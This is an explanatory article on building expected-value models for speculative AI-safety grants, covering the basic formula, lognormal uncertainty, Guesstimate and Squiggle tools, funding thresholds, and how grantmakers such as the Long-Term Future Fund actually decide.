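# Expected-value models for individual speculative grants on AI risk

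## How a grant's value is broken into parts and simulated

An expected-value model of a grant estimates the grant's value before anyone knows how the project will turn out. Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, so a one-in-five chance of winning $50 has an expected value of $10. To apply this to a grant, a grantmaker guesses a few quantities, mainly the chance that the project succeeds and the good it would do if it did, and multiplies them. Scientists call this a Fermi estimate, a rough figure for an unknown quantity found by splitting it into factors that are easier to guess. Funders who do it quickly while reading an application call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation, or BOTEC.

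Some funders and donors use expected-value models to compare projects that aim to reduce existential risk from AI, the risk that AI leads to human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They disagree about how much to trust the results. Some would model every large grant, some would rely on judgement and use the calculation as a check, and others think the inputs are so poorly grounded that the results mean little.

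### Speculative grants and who makes them

A speculative grant funds a project that will probably achieve little but might achieve a great deal. It might cover six months' salary for a researcher with an untested idea, or the first budget of an organisation that does not exist yet. EA Funds, a grantmaking project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, expects most of its early-stage grants to achieve little or nothing and an occasional very large success to make up for the rest.

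For years the Long-Term Future Fund was one of the main sources of small grants of this kind. From 2017 on, it made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. Its managers closed it in 2026. Their statement, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, mentions the arrival of other grantmakers, the managers' competing work, and the legal trouble that came with some of the most unusual grants. About $0.9 million of the remaining money goes to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page.

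Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest funder in AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is the most prominent individual donor. He and Moskovitz are both funding the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform where evaluators rank projects and each donor chooses which evaluators to follow. The platform will also distribute most of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money.

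### Why nobody can run the trial

Donors who buy malaria nets can look up randomised trials, in which some villages received nets and others did not. Nobody can run such trials for existential risk. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who wrote *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* for the charity evaluator SoGive, points out that an experimenter would have to start several copies of the world and try a different strategy in each. The effects are also very small. If a grant lowered a 10% risk of catastrophe by one chance in a million, the experimenter would need more than a trillion worlds in each arm of the trial to distinguish that effect from chance.

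Researchers can more easily test a grant's effect on an intermediate outcome. For example, a fellowship could admit some applicants by lottery, or compare those who just cleared its bar with those who just missed it, and see who did better. Few organisations have tried this, and Sempere notes that most types of project in this field have too few examples to yield a useful sample. Even a good trial would measure only the intermediate outcome, so somebody would still have to guess how much an additional capable researcher lowers the risk.

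The remaining option is to estimate from personal belief. In Sempere's version, the evaluator follows a project's path to impact, estimates the chance of success at each step, and estimates the size of the effect at the end. Sempere warns that other people may reject the numbers, and that past a certain point "you yourself might not trust the estimates you have produced". In a list of ten ways to judge such projects, Sempere gives direct estimates of risk only a "maybe". He prefers counting intermediate outputs, such as research papers weighted for quality, and simple checks on whether a project is absurdly good or bad value. But a funder choosing between ten good papers and one good policy briefing needs a common unit, and finding one again requires estimates of risk or direct comparisons of value. Scoring rubrics do not supply this unit, since a project with twice the points need not be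 twice as valuable.

### The basic formula

The simplest model has four inputs:

*value per dollar = probability of success × risk reduced if it succeeds × counterfactual share ÷ cost*

The probability of success is the chance that the project reaches a stated result. The choice of result matters, because "the team publishes a paper" may be ten times as likely as "a leading AI company adopts the method". A modeller can also estimate this probability in steps. For example, if the research has a 50% chance of working, and a company would adopt working research 40% of the time, the probability of success is 20%.

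The second factor is how much success would reduce existential risk, usually measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point, or 0.01%). The estimate has to match the definition of success. If success means only that a paper is published, the estimate must allow for the likelihood that nobody acts on it.

The counterfactual share is the part of the project's value that would not exist without the grant. If another funder would certainly have paid for the same work, the share is zero. A share of 50% could mean that there was an even chance of someone else paying. Cost is the size of the grant plus, strictly speaking, the hours the funder spends on it.

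A hypothetical $100,000 grant funds a project with a 20% chance of success. Success would cut existential risk by 0.01 basis points (one chance in a million), and the counterfactual share is 50%. The expected effect is 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.001 basis points. Dividing the cost by that effect gives $100 million per basis point. People usually quote the result in dollars per basis point, where lower is better, and some funders set a minimum standard for grants in the same unit.

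Because the formula only multiplies and divides, if any factor is off by some multiple, the answer is off by the same multiple. But some factors can be much further off than others. The true chance of success can be at most five times the guess of 20%, and the true counterfactual share at most double the guess of 50%. The estimate of 0.01 basis points could be off by a factor of a hundred in either direction, and no observation would reveal the error.

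The formula also leaves out any benefit from failure and any harm from success. A project that fails may still train a good researcher, and one that succeeds may speed up the technology it was meant to make safe. A more complete model adds a term for each.

### From a single number to a range

A modeller who is unsure of the 0.01 can enter a range instead, such as 90% confidence that success would cut risk by between 0.001 and 0.1 basis points. The standard choice for such a quantity is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The median is then 0.01, and the true value is as likely to be more than ten times the median as less than a tenth of it.

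The mean of a lognormal distribution equals the median multiplied by *e* to the power σ²/2, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. A 90% interval spans 3.29σ, so here σ is ln(0.1 ÷ 0.001) ÷ 3.29, or 1.40. The mean is therefore 0.01 × *e*^0.98, about 0.027 basis points. Using the mean instead of the median in the formula raises the grant's expected effect from 0.001 to 0.0027 basis points and lowers the cost from $100 million to about $38 million per basis point.

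Both calculations use the same information about the project and the same median, 0.01. The results differ because the range is lopsided. The true value can be at most 0.01 below the median, but it can be 0.09 or more above it. Averaging just the two ends of the interval gives about 0.05, five times the median.

Such a distribution has a long tail, meaning that a few very large, improbable values account for much of the average. Here the true effect has only about a 24% chance of reaching the mean. The top 5% of the distribution accounts for 40% of the mean, and the bottom half for 8%. The figure of $38 million therefore depends heavily on effects above 0.1 basis points, the top of the modeller's range. If the modeller rules those effects out, the cost goes back up to about $60 million. If the modeller is less certain and widens the range to between 0.0001 and 1, the median stays the same,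 but the cost drops to about $2 million per basis point. Greater uncertainty can thus make a grant look like better value, which is a good reason to ask for the range behind any published average.

A funder who wants the largest expected reduction in risk should still use the mean, because expected value is the mean. The median is little help with speculative grants. This grant has an 80% chance of failing, so its median outcome is zero.

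The order of averaging and dividing changes the result. The $38 million comes from averaging the effect first and then dividing the cost by that average. Calculating dollars per basis point for each possible effect, and then averaging, gives about $266 million for the same grant. Sempere warns about this, and one of the models in the piece is an extreme case. It works from the top down, starting with the whole AI safety community, because one researcher's effect is too small a number to picture. Sempere guesses that the community has reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%, that it numbers 300 to 10,000 people, that each costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year, and that careers so far have lasted three to seven years. Dividing total cost by total effect gives a range from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of $26.7 million. In the same simulation, the average of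 the dollar figures is about $94 billion per basis point, while inverting the average effect per dollar gives about $7 million. Only the second figure is based on the expected value per dollar, which a funder can use.

Working from the top down also has a weakness, since it values the average community member to date and a new grant may do much better or worse. SoGive doubted all four inputs too, suspecting, for example, that the risk reduction could be higher and the careers much shorter.

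### Guesstimate and Squiggle

A calculator is enough when only one input is uncertain. With several, modellers use Monte Carlo simulation. Guesstimate's *Monte Carlo Simulations* page describes how the computer draws a value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The results approximate the distribution of the answer. If the inputs are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means, so simulation adds only an estimate of the spread. Simulation becomes necessary when the model has branches ("if the first year fails, the second year's money stays in the bank") or when inputs rise and fall together.

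Simulation also avoids the common mistake of multiplying all the pessimistic guesses together and then all the optimistic ones, which makes the range too wide. If three independent lognormal factors each have a 90% interval spanning a factor of 100, multiplying the endpoints gives a range spanning a factor of a million. The 90% interval of their product spans a factor of only about 2,900, because three extreme draws rarely coincide. Sempere writes that multiplying many wide distributions often produces narrower ones. The product here is narrower than the millionfold range, but it is still far wider than any one of its factors.

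Guesstimate is a spreadsheet built for this purpose by Ozzie Gooen, who announced it in *Guesstimate* (2015) as a free alternative to expensive Excel plug-ins and statistics packages. A cell can hold a range instead of a number, running from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and the program draws about 5,000 samples for each calculation. Arrows show which cells feed into which. One of the first commenters on the announcement had already used it to estimate how much a marginal AI safety researcher reduces the risk of extinction. Another thought the final range in a model of a British politician's influence was suspiciously narrow, perhaps because the model used single numbers for some shaky inputs. The simulation includes an input's uncertainty only if the user enters it. The tutorial *Guesstimate: Why and how to use it* recommends the program for making and sharing Fermi estimates, but calls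 it clunky for models with many connections.

Squiggle, from the same developers, does the job in text. It is a small programming language in which a variable can be a whole distribution. *Announcing Squiggle Early Access* (2022) reported that the Future Fund, a short-lived grantmaker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had begun trying it out for valuing grants. The invented grant takes a few lines:

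```
cost = 100000
pSuccess = 0.2
riskReduced = 0.001 to 0.1   // basis points, 90% interval
counterfactual = 0.5
effect = pSuccess * riskReduced * counterfactual
costAtMean = cost / mean(effect)       // about 38 million
costAtMedian = cost / median(effect)   // about 100 million
```

Replacing `0.2` with `bernoulli(0.2)` makes each draw either a success or a failure. Four in five draws are then zero, so the median effect is zero and the last line would divide by zero. The mean doesn't change, but it is harder to estimate. Squiggle draws 1,000 samples by default, and with so few, a typical run gives a mean that is off by nearly a fifth. One run might give $32 million per basis point and the next $46 million. Drawing more samples fixes this.

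The choice between the programs depends mostly on the model's size and audience. The 2023 tutorial *Squiggle: Why and how to use it* suggests Guesstimate for simple models that many people will read, Squiggle for medium-sized ones by people comfortable with code, and Python for anything larger. *Announcing Squiggle Hub* (2023), which introduced a website for sharing Squiggle models, says that Squiggle handles very skewed ranges much better than Guesstimate does. AI risk models tend to contain such ranges. Neither program is a full statistical package. Squiggle, for example, cannot be used to infer from a run of failed projects how likely the next one is to succeed, or to work backwards from other evidence in this way.

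Guesstimate and Squiggle still work, but their development has stopped. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (2026), Gooen announced a move to AI safety work at Google DeepMind. This leaves the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), the small nonprofit behind both, without full-time staff. QURI will keep Guesstimate and Squiggle Hub online with security updates, and has the money to do so for at least four years. Gooen also doubted that Squiggle offers enough to large companies, partly because language models have changed what people need from such tools.

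### Which distribution for which input

The shape of a distribution is an assumption like any other, and the wrong one can produce nonsense. Someone who enters the chance of success as `0.05 to 0.8` gets a lognormal distribution with the desired median of 20%, and also a chance of success above 100% in about 3% of the draws. Sempere uses beta distributions for probabilities, since these stay between 0 and 1, and lognormal ones for quantities with no upper limit. Guesstimate's *Distributions* page agrees, and gives the reasoning for the second: a lognormal shape arises when many positive, independent factors multiply together, as a normal one does when many independent items add up. In Squiggle, the choices for a grant might look like this:

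| Input | Distribution | In Squiggle |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, counterfactual share | Beta | `beta({mean: 0.2, stdev: 0.1})` |
| Whether the project succeeds in a given draw | Bernoulli | `bernoulli(0.2)` |
| Risk reduced on success | Lognormal | `0.001 to 0.1` |
| Total of many separate budget items | Normal | `normal({p5: 90000, p95: 110000})` |
| An effect that may be good or bad | Mixture | `mixture([0.001 to 0.1, -(0.001 to 0.1)], [0.9, 0.1])` |

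The last row includes possible harm, which a lognormal distribution cannot express because it never goes below zero. It uses a mixture, which Squiggle's *Dist* reference page describes as a weighted list of distributions. In this mixture, nine successes in ten reduce risk and the tenth increases it by a similar amount. For the invented grant, this lowers the mean effect by a fifth and raises the cost per basis point from $38 million to about $47 million. Sempere takes the danger seriously because early work on AI safety may have drawn attention to how powerful AI would be and so helped to start the companies now racing to build it.

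The interval's confidence level matters as much as the distribution's shape. Squiggle treats `0.001 to 0.1` as a 90% interval. Version 0.7.0 added a way to enter 80% and 50% intervals because users had asked for it, according to QURI's *Squiggle 0.7.0* release note. If the modeller of the invented grant was only 80% sure that the value lay between the same two endpoints, the mean effect nearly doubles and the cost falls to about $20 million per basis point.

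## The case for writing an explicit model

The invented $100,000 grant costs anywhere from $2 million to $100 million per basis point, depending on the range a modeller enters and the average they use. People who build these models know how unstable they are, but argue that a funder who refuses to write numbers down still relies on numbers implicitly. Zach Stein-Perlman, who researches priorities for AI safety donors, opens the series *Shut Up and Multiply* with a line from Pascal: "You must wager. It is not optional." Suppose a funder's bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which it will make a grant, is $50 million per basis point. If it approves the invented grant, it has in effect judged that the project cuts existential risk by at least 0.002 basis points, even if nobody thought of that figure. A funder with no stated bar makes a similar judgement whenever it picks one application over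 another.

This argument shows that the guesses exist, but writing a guess down doesn't by itself improve it. The rest of the case is about what people can do with the written numbers.

### What the numbers are good for

One use of an explicit model is to tell a good project from a far better one. In *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026), Stein-Perlman compares two grantmakers. One finds a $1 million project worth ten times the bar and moves money to it from a project just at the bar, which adds $9 million of value. The other gets a $1 million project funded at 1.5 times the bar, which adds $500,000, an eighteenth as much. Reviewers might well call both projects "excellent". The calculation assumes that a grantmaker can recognise a project worth ten times the bar in advance, which critics of modelling doubt.

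Stein-Perlman expects cost-effectiveness to vary even more between areas of work than within them, so the most important comparisons are between unlike things, such as improving the US government's handling of AI and paying for technical research. *My cost-effectiveness unit* describes the search for a single unit to cover both. It calls the surrounding grantmaking "only partially moneyball-pilled", after the book about a baseball team that picked players by statistics.

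Even rough numbers can change a decision. Michael Dickens, who writes about his own donations, used to ignore work on how advanced AI will treat animals, because AI escaping human control seemed a bigger problem. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* gives the short calculation that changed his mind. Suppose there is an 80% chance that an AI aligned with human wishes would also be good for animals. That leaves a 20% chance of a bad outcome, yet work on this problem gets much less than 20% as much money as AI safety. If the good done by an extra dollar falls roughly in proportion to the money a field already has, a donation to the animal work does more good. Because the calculation is written out, a critic can dispute its assumptions that the two outcomes are about equally bad and that money buys progress on both problems equally easily.

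A written model can also narrow a dispute to one input. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, commissioned models that estimate the benefits of its training programmes in quality-adjusted research years (years of safety research weighted for quality and timing). The programmes' ranking depended on how much less a year of research is worth if it happens a year later. The Center assumed 20% less. Someone who expects safety research to become more useful as AI advances can enter a negative figure and see how the ranking changes. Without the model, that person and the Center might have argued about whether students make better recruits than professionals.

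### Ten ways to estimate value

Sempere makes a more limited case. His list in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* gives these verdicts:

| Method | Feasible? | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Impossible | No |
| Shapley values | Even more impossible | No |
| Natural experiments | Unlikely | No |
| Direct estimates of risk reduced | With effort | Maybe |
| Asking people to compare projects' value | Yes | Maybe |
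| Counting intermediate outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Sanity checks and thresholds | Yes | Yes |
| Other funders as a benchmark | Yes | Not really |
| Expert intuition | Yes | In moderation |
| Scoring rubrics | Yes | No |

Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result among everyone who contributed, are less practical than trials because calculating them would take even more copies of the world. Sempere still treats both as ideals that practical estimates should approximate. For example, he suggests reducing a project's estimated impact in proportion to the number of people or steps that success requires.

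He objects to rubrics partly because a checklist may give too little weight to whatever matters most. If a rubric scores the team, the plan and the size of the benefit from 1 to 5 and adds the scores, a project with a hundred times the benefit of another can gain at most four points for it. A weaker team and plan could cancel out those points. In the multiplication formula, the same advantage makes the project a hundred times as valuable, other things being equal.

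Copying other funders has different problems. Two funders may each wait for the other to pay, or each may read the other's hesitation as a bad sign. Sempere also says the Long-Term Future Fund tended to spend only about an hour on each grant, so he saw little reason to defer to it. He accepts expert intuition in moderation, mostly because the field has not built enough estimation tools to do without it.

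The thresholds Sempere recommends need much less precision than a full model. For the lower one, he reasons that people trying to reduce existential risk would gladly spend all their money to eliminate it. He puts that money at $3 billion to $15 billion and the risk at 7% to 30%, which gives about $5.4 million per basis point. A funder should eagerly take anything cheaper. For the upper one, he imagines the largest effort humanity could plausibly mount, in which 10 to 100 million people work for 5 to 50 years to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from 100% to zero. That costs about $3 billion per basis point, and he would reject anything more expensive.

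The upper threshold is more than 500 times the lower one, and many grants will fall between them, including the invented grant at $38 million per basis point. Sempere's remaining test is whether the money would do more good in ordinary technical safety research. His top-down model of the AI safety community gives a cost of about $7 million per basis point for that research, so the invented grant fails. But the test depends on the kind of direct risk estimate to which he gives only a "maybe".

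### Neyman's working group

Eric Neyman, an AI safety researcher, started advising donors in late 2025 after modelling the value of donations to a congressional campaign. Neyman had wondered why nobody else in a community that cares so much about effective giving was producing such detailed analyses. Neyman's explanation was that existing organisations vet grants slowly and mostly avoid politics. They do not recommend individual candidates, partly for legal reasons.

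Neyman, Stein-Perlman and a few others are trying to fill that gap in their spare time. They look for donation opportunities that might be among the best, including urgent and political ones, and quickly estimate the cost-effectiveness of each. They collect the results in a guide and advise people who give more than $30,000 a year. Their early favourites included the campaigns of politicians likely to champion AI safety, and efforts to teach decision-makers about catastrophic risks.

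Stein-Perlman calls the approach "BOTEC maximalism". He puts numbers on things whenever possible and relies heavily on them in decisions, and he knows of nobody outside the team who does the same. Most of his calculations use single numbers instead of ranges, which is enough to calculate the expected value of a product of independent inputs if each number is a mean. Single numbers are also easier for colleagues to check and dispute. When Stein-Perlman attached a Squiggle model to *Most Anthropic equity that will ever be used for longtermist philanthropy*, a post arguing that donors should sell most of their Anthropic shares, a reader complained that such models are much harder to follow than text.

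Political giving is probably a favourable case for this method. A modeller can at least estimate a campaign's chance of winning from polls and a long record of past elections, but has no comparable data for a new research agenda.

### Models drafted by AI

One practical objection to modelling small grants was that it took too long. Gooen needed two to three hours to build a model in Squiggle, while an entire grant took the Long-Term Future Fund about one hour. Even subject experts often struggled with the code and made mistakes.

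*Introducing Squiggle AI* (Gooen, 2025) presents a tool that uses a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write Squiggle code from a plain request. The tool runs the code, fixes errors and can revise its estimates. A run usually took between 20 seconds and three minutes, cost 10 to 35 cents and produced 100 to 200 lines of code. Gooen's own time per model fell to 10 to 30 minutes. Over several months, only 30 people outside the team used the tool, running it 168 times in total.

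Gooen had no measure of the models' quality, because nobody knows the true cost-effectiveness of most things people would ask about. The models were often highly overconfident and left out important considerations, and different runs of the same question often reached very different results. One model estimated the social benefits of smoking for a teenager at $500 to $2,000 a year. For a European rule that keeps bottle caps attached to bottles, two runs agreed on a cost of about €5.1 billion and on an estimate of the health benefit that Gooen thought was wildly overconfident if it was supposed to include sea life. Gooen advised generating two to four models for each question and changing them heavily. Users can learn from disagreement among the models that a question is harder than any one of them makes it appear, but models that agree may share the same mistake.

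Newer language models can search the web, which Squiggle AI could not, but searching can bring in false inputs too. For *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to help find sources and build a calculator for the value of a career in the field. Under assumptions meant to be very conservative, the calculator estimated that a new researcher does as much good as someone giving about $5 million a year to top global health charities. One central input was a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe, attributed to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, but the group's published estimate was 25%. The calculator also relied on a January 2026 Samotsvety forecast that did not exist.

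The calculator looked well researched because it came with adjustable menus and a list of 22 cited works. Almost six weeks passed before a member of Samotsvety noticed both errors. Hazem could not work out where the 0.75% had come from, and warned that other numbers were probably wrong too. Correcting that one input would multiply the result by roughly 33 and strengthen the conclusion, since the error made AI safety work look less valuable. On the day the piece came out, Dickens had pointed out that the model's structure left out any chance of safety research doing harm.

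The episode supports the argument for publishing models, since outsiders found mistakes that the modeller had missed. It also suggests that as drafting gets easier, checking becomes a larger share of the work. In some fields the checking is fairly straightforward. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Automated Health Economic Model Development* (2026) describes a test in which an AI system built four models from a sheet of costs and probabilities it was given, and its models were compared with versions that people had programmed. A grantmaker can check an AI's code and arithmetic in much the same way. But nobody can reliably estimate how much a successful project would reduce existential risk, and a more capable AI doesn't remove that difficulty.

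Demand for quick evaluation is growing. In *We're building grantmaking.ai*, Brooks (2026) expected billions of dollars in new money for AI safety and too few grantmakers to handle it, especially for smaller projects. The new platform's first round offered $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. For grants that small, a funder can justify spending half an hour on a model, but not a week. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy, complained that estimates in this field go out of date quickly. Quick models partly address this because a funder can rerun them after an election or a new research result.

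### What the modellers concede

The Center for AI Safety wanted its models to support decisions without determining them. Most of the assumptions began as quick, second-hand guesses, which staff then adjusted for consistency. The models also didn't account for how programmes affect one another, so a programme with a low score could still be worth running alongside the others.

Stein-Perlman thinks most people are right not to copy his method, because their calculations are often "much worse than mere intuition", even among many mathematically minded people. He believes his own team succeeds because it is good at valuing very different goals and small enough to talk through its disagreements. He thinks others can mostly just compare a new project with a few familiar ones whose standing they already know. He offers no track record to show that his team is an exception, and admits that he lacks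 good feedback.

Public models remain rare. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked for estimates like those GiveWell publishes for global health charities. Dickens replied that the inputs would be made up, that readers would disagree about them, and that changing them would radically change the results, but he still thought people should make more such estimates. An adviser at Longview Philanthropy, which helps large donors, said that Longview does use them. Austin Chen of Manifund, a charitable funding platform, noted that big funders gain little by publishing theirs, since they will get their money anyway and would open themselves to criticism. Manifund had considered producing such estimates itself, and *GiveWell for AI safety* set out a first attempt based on about 20 hours of thought. By April 2026, Chen could point to one published analysis, of AI safety channels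 on YouTube, and had no others planned.

Sempere has lost some of his enthusiasm too. SoGive commissioned his *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* several years before he posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2026. When he posted it, he said that he could probably not write it now, because he had lost the "youthful innocence" to believe that the effort was worthwhile, given how funding institutions behave.

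## The case for judgement first and calculation as a check

Few AI safety grantmakers work the way Neyman's group does. Most read the application, ask people they trust about the applicant, and compare the project with others they have funded. They do a calculation if the decision seems to depend on it.

### Hits-based giving

The best-known defence of this approach is *Hits-based giving* (2016) by Holden Karnofsky, who at the time approved Open Philanthropy's grants together with Cari Tuna. He said that Open Philanthropy was willing to fund projects that were more than 90% likely to fail. He considered a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths and one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 equally attractive, but he suspected that most of the best opportunities were long shots. For example, the Rockefeller Foundation paid for crop research that many people credit with starting the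 Green Revolution and saving over a billion people from starvation. One such success could make up for many failures. Karnofsky admitted that nobody had counted the failures behind his examples.

He concluded that a funder looking for hits should not require strong evidence. Strong evidence usually takes long, well-funded work to collect, so a funder that insists on it will mostly support ideas that others have already explored. He also worried that staff who expect to defend a grant in public might avoid one whose case rests on years of conversations and scattered details. Open Philanthropy therefore had its staff argue for grants internally and had other people write the public explanation after the decision.

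Karnofsky still wanted to maximise expected value. Ideally, he wrote, a funder would assign a probability to every outcome, but in practice he often considered only how much good a project would do if it fully succeeded and how much damage it might do if it was misguided. This shortcut leaves out the chance of success, so a project with a one-in-ten chance looks the same as one with a one-in-10,000 chance of achieving the same thing. Somebody still has to judge which is more likely to succeed, and Karnofsky wanted to leave that to whichever staff member knew the field best. He thought a compromise among many people would rarely produce an extraordinary grant.

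### Comparison with a breakeven grant

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers explained in 2023 how they used calculation. One guessed that the fund made explicit estimates for 5 to 20% of grants, with whoever handled the application deciding whether to make one. Another had estimated the value of whole classes of grants, such as those for independent researchers or websites, and then applied rules of thumb to individual cases. A third manager more often compared an application with a "breakeven" grant, one only just worth making.

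Suppose the breakeven grant costs $40,000 and a new applicant asks for $120,000. The comparison then goes like this:

1. Divide the new grant's cost by the breakeven grant's cost, which gives 3.
2. Imagine a convenient number of grants like the new one, say 10.
3. Multiply the two numbers to find how many breakeven grants the same money would buy. Here it is 30, and either set costs $1.2 million.
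4. Fund the applicant if the 10 new grants would do more good than the 30 breakeven ones.

The number in step 2 is there to avoid fractions. If the new grant cost 2.5 times as much as the breakeven one, the manager could compare two new grants with five breakeven ones.

Suppose both grants are meant to produce a capable safety researcher, and the breakeven grant has a 10% chance of doing so and the new one 40%. The 30 breakeven grants would produce three researchers on average and the 10 new ones four, so the new grant is a third better per dollar. The manager doesn't have to estimate how much one capable researcher reduces existential risk, which was the input to the basic formula that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, because it multiplies both sides and cancels.

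This is a strong argument for comparing grants, but only when the same unknown factor affects both. If one grant trains a researcher and the other pays for advice to a government, the manager has to guess how the two effects compare. Suppose the 90% interval for each effect spans a factor of 100 and the errors are independent. The interval for their ratio then spans a factor of about 670, so the comparison is less certain than either estimate alone. When the grants do share a factor, a modeller can also cancel it, by leaving it out or using the same random draw for both projects. Showing that a grant is better than the breakeven grant also doesn't show that the breakeven grant is worth making.

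The breakeven point also moves. In 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund described a typical borderline applicant as a recent graduate of a top university who wants several months' pay for a project that excites a mentor but not the fund's managers. The median such application was just good enough to fund before November 2022 and fell slightly short afterwards. One manager scored each application from -5 to +5, others could add their own scores, and the fund approved the application if the average passed a threshold. The fund raised this threshold from 2.0 to 2.5 and then, as money ran short, to 2.9. The scores mostly expressed how likely an application was to deserve funding, not how cost-effective it was, and managers scored the obvious cases loosely.

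Managers also used benchmarks for broader questions. When a reader of Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* asked how much money in 2028 would be worth as much as a safety researcher's work, one manager said the fund could in principle "Monte Carlo this out", but instead started from the cost of the least promising researcher worth funding, about $100,000 a year. At a 10% discount rate, paying that amount every year forever costs $1 million today, or $1.6 million in 2028. The manager concluded that such a researcher's work was worth $1 million to $2 million, and that a decent number of people might be worth ten times as much. Another manager's "wild guess" was $500,000 to $10 million.

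### Alex Turner's grant

EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) gives an example of qualitative reasoning about one application. Alex Turner, a third-year doctoral student in computer science, asked for money to spend less time teaching and more on AI safety. He had designed a way to measure an AI system's side effects, so that developers could build systems that avoid large ones. The Long-Term Future Fund gave him $30,000.

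Oliver Habryka, the manager who wrote up the grant, liked the way Turner worked. Turner had taught himself the mathematics and reviewed the textbooks in public. He had started on open problems before finishing the usual background reading, asked for criticism early, and soon made original contributions. But Habryka thought that research on side effects was very unlikely to solve the central problems of AI safety, and several other researchers agreed. He decided in favour of the grant because other researchers whose judgement he trusted were excited about the work. Without their support, he would have worried that the grant might draw attention away from better approaches, and he would probably not have recommended a grant, or at least not one of that size.

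A simple model would have handled this grant badly. If success meant that Turner's method solved a central problem, Habryka's own estimate would have put the grant's value close to zero. The argument for it relied more on the chance that Turner would become a good researcher, perhaps on some other topic, and that others would copy his way of working. A modeller could add both possibilities and the possible harm, but Habryka would have had to supply every number, including how much weight to give colleagues who disagreed with him. A model's inputs come from the same judgements a grantmaker would make without one, and multiplying them adds no new information about the applicant.

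Much of what a grantmaker knows about people is also hard to express in a formula. An estimate of "40% chance of success" could summarise Turner's habits, his early results and his colleagues' praise, but the same figure could describe a more experienced applicant with a worse idea. A grantmaker can use the reasons behind the estimate to work out what to ask next and what would change the decision.

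### Grantmakers' time

Bergal (2023), in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, reported that the fund received 211 applications in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023. It had the equivalent of about one and a half full-time staff. At 1,800 hours a year each, that is roughly three hours per application for all their work, including raising money and answering email. These numbers make Sempere's figure of about an hour per grant plausible. For most grants, one manager evaluated the application and the chair quickly checked the evaluation.

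Gooen took two to three hours to build each Squiggle model by hand. At that rate, modelling every application would have taken 65% to 98% of the staff's time. At the 10 to 30 minutes Gooen needed with AI help, it would have taken 5% to 16%, plus any extra checking. Lack of time is therefore a weaker reason not to model applications than it was in 2023, especially if a fund models only its borderline cases.

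Larger funders are short of time too. Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 with money from Good Ventures, its main funding partner. It told job applicants that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually go unspent for another year. A grantmaker who left that year estimated that the whole field had the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time grantmakers, and had regularly seen colleagues reject or delay promising proposals because nobody had time to evaluate them.

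Besides choosing between applications, Coefficient Giving's staff look for gaps in the field, recruit founders to fill them and persuade existing groups to be more ambitious. Modelling leaves them less time for this, and they can only model projects that somebody has already thought of.

Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund when it closed, doubts that a shortage of evaluators' time is the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* puts more weight on noticing important things that others have missed. Parikh thinks full-time grantmakers rarely develop a deep understanding of a field because they spend too little time doing the work they fund. The fund therefore relied largely on part-time grantmakers who spent most of their week on research, policy or running organisations.

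### How funders decide in 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time team. EA Funds describes it in hits-based terms and promises quarterly reports on what it funds and why, but the announcement doesn't mention cost-effectiveness calculations. Some of the Long-Term Future Fund's former managers also make grants through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund). ARM Fund uses the same scale from -5 to +5, with a threshold of about 2.5 to 3, according to its *Our grantmaking process*.

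Habryka's new platform relies entirely on comparisons. *Lightcone Commons* asks each evaluator to set the order in which projects get funded. The best project gets money until another dollar there would do no more good than a dollar for the next project, then both get funded, and so on. Evaluators have to judge when a project has enough money, but they don't have to estimate how much it reduces existential risk. *Lightcone Commons* recommends that donors spend about 10 hours choosing evaluators, or about 50 if they want to judge the projects themselves.

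Coefficient Giving uses back-of-the-envelope calculations in areas other than AI, such as vaccine research, farm animal welfare and lead detection, according to the entry *Coefficient Giving* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Those areas have more scientific evidence to calculate from. Coefficient Giving's staff say that some good AI organisations have funding gaps because an extra grant would fall below its bar for return on investment, but they didn't say how they estimate that return.

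Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, made five AI grants in the first half of 2026. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (Founders Pledge, 2026) justifies the grants by their timing and the gaps they fill, without estimating their cost-effectiveness. One grant gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and press work to defend the country's AI safety institutions. Founders Pledge argued that defending these institutions now would cost far less than rebuilding them later.

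One line of arithmetic, which takes about a minute, would make that argument easier to check. If rebuilding the institutions cost $50 million, for example, the grant would pay for itself by lowering the chance of losing them by 0.2 percentage points. Readers could then ask whether polls and newspaper coverage are likely to have that much effect.

### Checking unwritten estimates

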